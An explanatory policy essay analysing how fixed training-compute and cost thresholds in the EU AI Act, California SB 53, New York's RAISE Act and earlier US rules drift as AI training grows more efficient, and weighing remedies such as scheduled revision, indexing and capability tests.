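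The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold for general-purpose models. The version of 27 July 2026, published as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

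The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and Article 51 obliges it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July text.

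California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer of these models must publish basic information about them and report serious safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The California Assembly, in its analysis of the bill, calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

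By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The original test required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amending bill (New York Assembly, 2026) dropped the cost test and set a start date of 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and must report any recommended updates each year from 2028, but the bill doesn't explicitly allow it to change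 the thresholds.

Illinois adopted the same figures in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). That summary still lists New York's $100 million cost test, which the amendments removed.

Congress could replace all three state laws. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A June 2026 executive order already takes a different approach to choosing models, calling for a classified benchmark of hacking ability to determine which ones the government should examine before release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily.

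### Two abandoned rules

The 10²⁶ figure comes from a US executive order of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023). The order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed could finish a 10²⁶ training run in under 12 days. The Secretary of Commerce was to update these figures regularly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

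California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027. The agency could not have changed the dollar amount, which would have risen with consumer prices. The bill would therefore not have covered a dangerous new model that cost $50 million to train, however low the agency set the compute threshold.

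| Rule | Status | Trigger | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
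| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | State agency, for the compute threshold only |
| US executive order | Revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Secretary of Commerce |

### Why running costs are the wrong measure

All of these compute and cost thresholds apply to training, so an index of the cost of running a model doesn't measure how far they have drifted. The two costs can move in opposite directions, since a developer can spend more on training a small model to make later use cheaper. Falling profit margins also lower the price of using a model without changing the compute or money needed to train it.

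Using the wrong index would cause large errors. If a regulator applied Roodman and Bye's thirteenfold yearly fall to a model that cost $100 million to train, it would estimate that training an equally capable model three years later would cost about $45,500. Estimates based on training would give a figure closer to $1.1 million.

### How much less training a given capability needs

Training gets cheaper because developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability and because each operation costs less. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. The number of operations needed for a given capability is harder to measure, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

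Ho and colleagues estimate this rate from the relationship

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b captures the quality of the training methods. They estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe, then track how b rises over time.

The estimated yearly saving in compute is sensitive to k, the number of capability points gained from a tenfold increase in compute. Suppose leading models gain 11 points a year while their training compute grows fourfold. If k is 10, the extra compute accounts for about 6 of the 11 points and better methods account for the other 5, which is equivalent to a 3.2-fold saving in compute. If k is 8, better methods account for 6.2 points, and the saving rises to 5.9-fold.

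Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate. A distilled model seems to need little training because the count excludes the training of the larger model it imitates. The exclusion makes sense for measuring progress in training methods, but a small developer can use distillation to reach a capability cheaply. An estimate without distilled models may therefore understate how fast the capability attainable below a fixed legal threshold rises.

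Ho and colleagues also discuss the more direct approach of looking for models that match an older one with less training compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between the two models, training compute fell nearly threefold a year, and because DeepSeek-V3 was the stronger model, the reduction at equal capability was probably larger. GPT-4's training compute is above the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3's is about a third of it.

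Threefold therefore looks like a cautious estimate. The top of the published range, 60-fold a year, is unlikely to hold for long. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP three years later, less than a five-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

If a capability needs A times less compute each year and a dollar buys H times as much computing, then after t years:

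compute needed = original compute / Aᵗ

training cost = original cost / (A × H)ᵗ

With A = 3 and H = 1.49, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train needs 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, and one that cost $100 million to train costs about $1.1 million. If algorithmic progress were tenfold a year (A = 10), they would need 10²³ FLOP and about $30,000. The dollar figures cover only computing and assume that cloud prices fall as fast as chips improve, which may not happen when chips are scarce.

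It takes about two years at the threefold rate for a capability at California's threshold to slip below the EU's.

Dollar thresholds drift further than compute thresholds, because cheaper chips let a developer do more training for the same money. One way to compare them is effective compute, the amount of computing that would have given the same capability with the methods of the starting year. Suppose that 10²⁶ FLOP costs exactly $100 million at the start:

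| Threshold after three years | FLOP at the line | Cost at the line | Effective compute, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | $30 million | 27 times |
| Fixed at $100 million | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | 89 times |
| $100 million, rising 3% a year with consumer prices | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | $109 million | 98 times |

The last row shows what would have happened under SB 1047, which tied its dollar threshold to a price index that was rising while training costs for a given capability fell.

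The table also shows why governments complain that a compute threshold is too low even though models trained with that much compute are becoming more capable. Crossing 10²⁶ FLOP costs a company $30 million instead of $100 million, so the rule covers more companies. But models as capable as those that first prompted the rule now take less compute to train, so they fall outside it.

*The Closing Window* warns that this drift could eventually make compute-based rules unworkable, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. At the rates above, it would take about seven years before a card at the same price could reach, with a year of training, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or about four years if algorithms improved tenfold a year.

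### Leaders reach new capabilities first

Whether this drift matters depends partly on who develops dangerous capabilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford to train a model to a given level (the access effect), and everyone, including the companies that spend most, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

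Suppose one developer spends $100 million on a training run and another spends $1 million. If training costs fall 4.5-fold a year, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's present level in about three years. By then, the larger developer has also improved, and it still trains with 100 times as much computing power. New capabilities therefore appear first at the companies that spend the most and spread to others later.

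Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that leading AI companies should test their models for new risks and share what they learn, and that governments should use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences. A threshold that covers only those companies can therefore still give early warning, even if it misses every later model with the same capability.

That warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and it can be shorter than three years. A misuser doesn't need to train a model if someone else releases a capable one for download, so the warning often lasts only until people can afford the misuse itself, not the training. The leader's advantage also shrinks if a small developer finds a better method and keeps it secret, or if extra computing power stops adding much to the dangerous skill.

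SB 53 covers only leading developers, but its legislative findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

A compute threshold meant to cover the leading developers has to rise as they train larger models, while one meant to cover a fixed level of dangerous capability has to fall as training gets more efficient. If the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years a threshold that started at 10²⁶ operations should have risen to 6.4 × 10²⁷ for the first purpose or fallen to 3.7 × 10²⁴ for the second, a difference of about 1,700-fold.

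The statutes differ on whether a threshold should follow the frontier or a fixed level of risk. California's department must keep the definition of a frontier model on models "at the frontier", which implies raising the threshold over time. SB 1047 told its agency to cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm, so its threshold would tend to fall as capability gets cheaper. The EU's text supports either reading. It refers to the state of the art, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* adds that thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and systemic risk. France and Germany's request for a higher figure makes sense only if the threshold is meant to follow the frontier.

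### Is training compute a good trigger?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter because more training compute generally means a more capable model. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, at little expense, and an outsider can check it against the chips and electricity used. Benchmark scores and user numbers can't be measured before a model exists. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine what precautions they need.

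California's SB 53 includes similar criteria. When the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a rule applies to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Researchers can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

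That example is weaker evidence against a compute threshold than it first seems. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so the smaller model used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gap still matters, but much of the apparent efficiency gain came from training a small model for longer, and a count of operations includes that extra training.

Hooker's objection is stronger for specialised models. A model trained only on biological sequences may be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot, which is why the 2023 order had a separate threshold for such models. SB 53 has no separate threshold, and its definition covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a purely biological model would not be covered at any size.

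Much of this disagreement is about the consequences of the filter's errors. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to publish some documents, which costs little compared with training the model, whereas if it misses a dangerous model, nobody has to examine that model. Heim and Koessler's case is therefore convincing for the light duties in the state laws, as long as there is another way to catch the models the filter misses. The EU has one, because the Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. The California and New York laws do not, and Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to them each year as training becomes more efficient.

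### Distillation and reasoning at run time

A developer can also get strong capabilities from a model whose own training stays below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power at run time.

Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁴. The large model meets California's definition, but the small one was trained with a twentieth of the required compute, and the statute's list of what to count doesn't mention training a teacher model.

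An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The version that the governor first signed covered distilled models only if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended act has no distillation clause. The $5 million test would have become looser over time, because if chips improve by 49 percent a year, $5 million buys 3.3 times as much training after three years.

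Run-time computing is harder to fit into these laws, and none of the training-compute laws that *Beyond Training* compares attaches any duty to it. The paper gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training FLOP if the model answers directly, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. That hundredfold reduction is about as large as four years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year.

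*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both, with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. As an invented example, let

score = log₁₀(training FLOP) + ½ × log₁₀(FLOP per answer)

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP scores 33.5 when it uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP reaches the same score if it uses 10¹⁹ FLOP per answer, 10,000 times as much.

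Customers decide how much run-time computing to buy, often long after release, so a developer couldn't know before training whether the model would pass the threshold. The law would have to assume a standard amount, such as the most computing a user could buy for $1,000. Falling running costs would then matter for training thresholds after all, because they make it cheaper to replace training with reasoning. If running costs fall thirteenfold a year, extra reasoning that costs $1,000 a task would cost less than 50 cents three years later.

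### What each remedy catches and misses

| Remedy | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | Steady drift | Sudden gains between revisions |
| Indexing to a published series | Drift at the measured rate | Models far more efficient than the average, and errors in the series |
| Capability tests | Efficient, distilled or specialised models | Skills that nobody tests and models that nobody submits |
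| Rules based on the developer's size | Large companies, however efficiently they train | Capable developers with little revenue |

Scheduled revision is the easiest option to add to existing laws. With threefold progress a year, a threshold revised annually drifts at most threefold between revisions, while one revised every three years drifts by up to a factor of 27. A regulator can avoid missing models by setting each threshold at the level it expects to need at the end of the period, though the threshold would then cover some weaker models at the start. The main weakness is that revisions may not happen. The European Commission has had the power to revise the EU's threshold but no fixed date for doing so, and it hasn't changed the number. California and New York have dates for revision but need their legislatures to make the changes.

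Indexing removes that delay because the threshold changes automatically with the series. The series has to match the purpose of the rule. A series for training efficiency would lower the threshold each year to follow a fixed capability. Hooker instead suggests a threshold that moves with each year's models, such as a top percentile, which would follow the frontier and stop covering old capabilities.

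Capability tests deal with the drift most directly, because a model that can carry out a serious attack fails the test whether it took 10²⁶ FLOP to train or 10²⁴. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so developers can't know in advance whether a rule will apply to them, and a classified benchmark makes planning even harder. A model may also refuse during the test but comply once someone removes its safeguards. Finally, someone has to decide which of the thousands of new models to test. A low compute threshold is a sensible way to do that, so capability tests are more likely to supplement compute thresholds than to replace them.

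A revenue test doesn't drift when training gets more efficient, but the state laws apply it in addition to the compute test, so it can only exempt developers from the stricter duties. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue that spends $300 million training frontier models would not have to publish a risk plan under California's law. It would have met New York's original definition of a large developer, which Mondaq describes as more than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models. That spending test would drift, since a given set of models costs less to train each year, but it measures the ability to build advanced AI more closely than revenue does.

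Studies by the European Commission's research arm also examined a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Reach is useful for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice from a widely used model, but it would miss a model that only ten people use for hacking.

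These remedies fail in different ways, so a combination would work better than any one alone. A law could keep a high compute threshold or a spending test for the leading developers, who are likely to reach new dangers first. It could also require a short capability test for any model above a much lower threshold that falls on a schedule. The law would also need to let regulators designate unusual models, as EU law does.

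### How errors pass into an indexed threshold

An index with the wrong rate of progress puts the threshold off by a growing factor. If the log rate of progress is really a, but the index measures m, then after t years the threshold is e^((a − m)t) times its correct level. Here is what happens after three years to a 10²⁶ threshold tied to an index that shows threefold yearly progress:

| Actual yearly progress | Correct threshold | Indexed threshold | Result |
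|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 times too low, so it covers weaker models |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Correct |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 times too high, so it misses dangerous models |

Published estimates of training efficiency differ by more than this, partly because many companies don't disclose their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. An indexed dollar threshold is also affected by any error in the estimated price of computing. If the index understates both the yearly efficiency gain and the yearly fall in computing prices by 0.2 each in natural logs, the threshold will be 3.3 times too high after three years.

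A mistake in the data can have the same effect. Zhu's correction of an error in an index of running prices lowered the yearly log rate from 0.73 to 0.51. If a training index had the same error and a law followed it for three years, the threshold would be about half its correct level. Correcting the index would then nearly double the threshold at once, and some developers would already have spent money complying with rules that should not have applied to them.

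Lawmakers can limit this damage by fixing the threshold for each model on the day its training starts, as SB 1047 did with cloud prices, and by applying corrections only to later training runs. They can also cap how far the threshold moves in one year. But if training really became ten times more efficient in a year, a cap of fivefold per year would leave the threshold at twice its correct level until the next adjustment.
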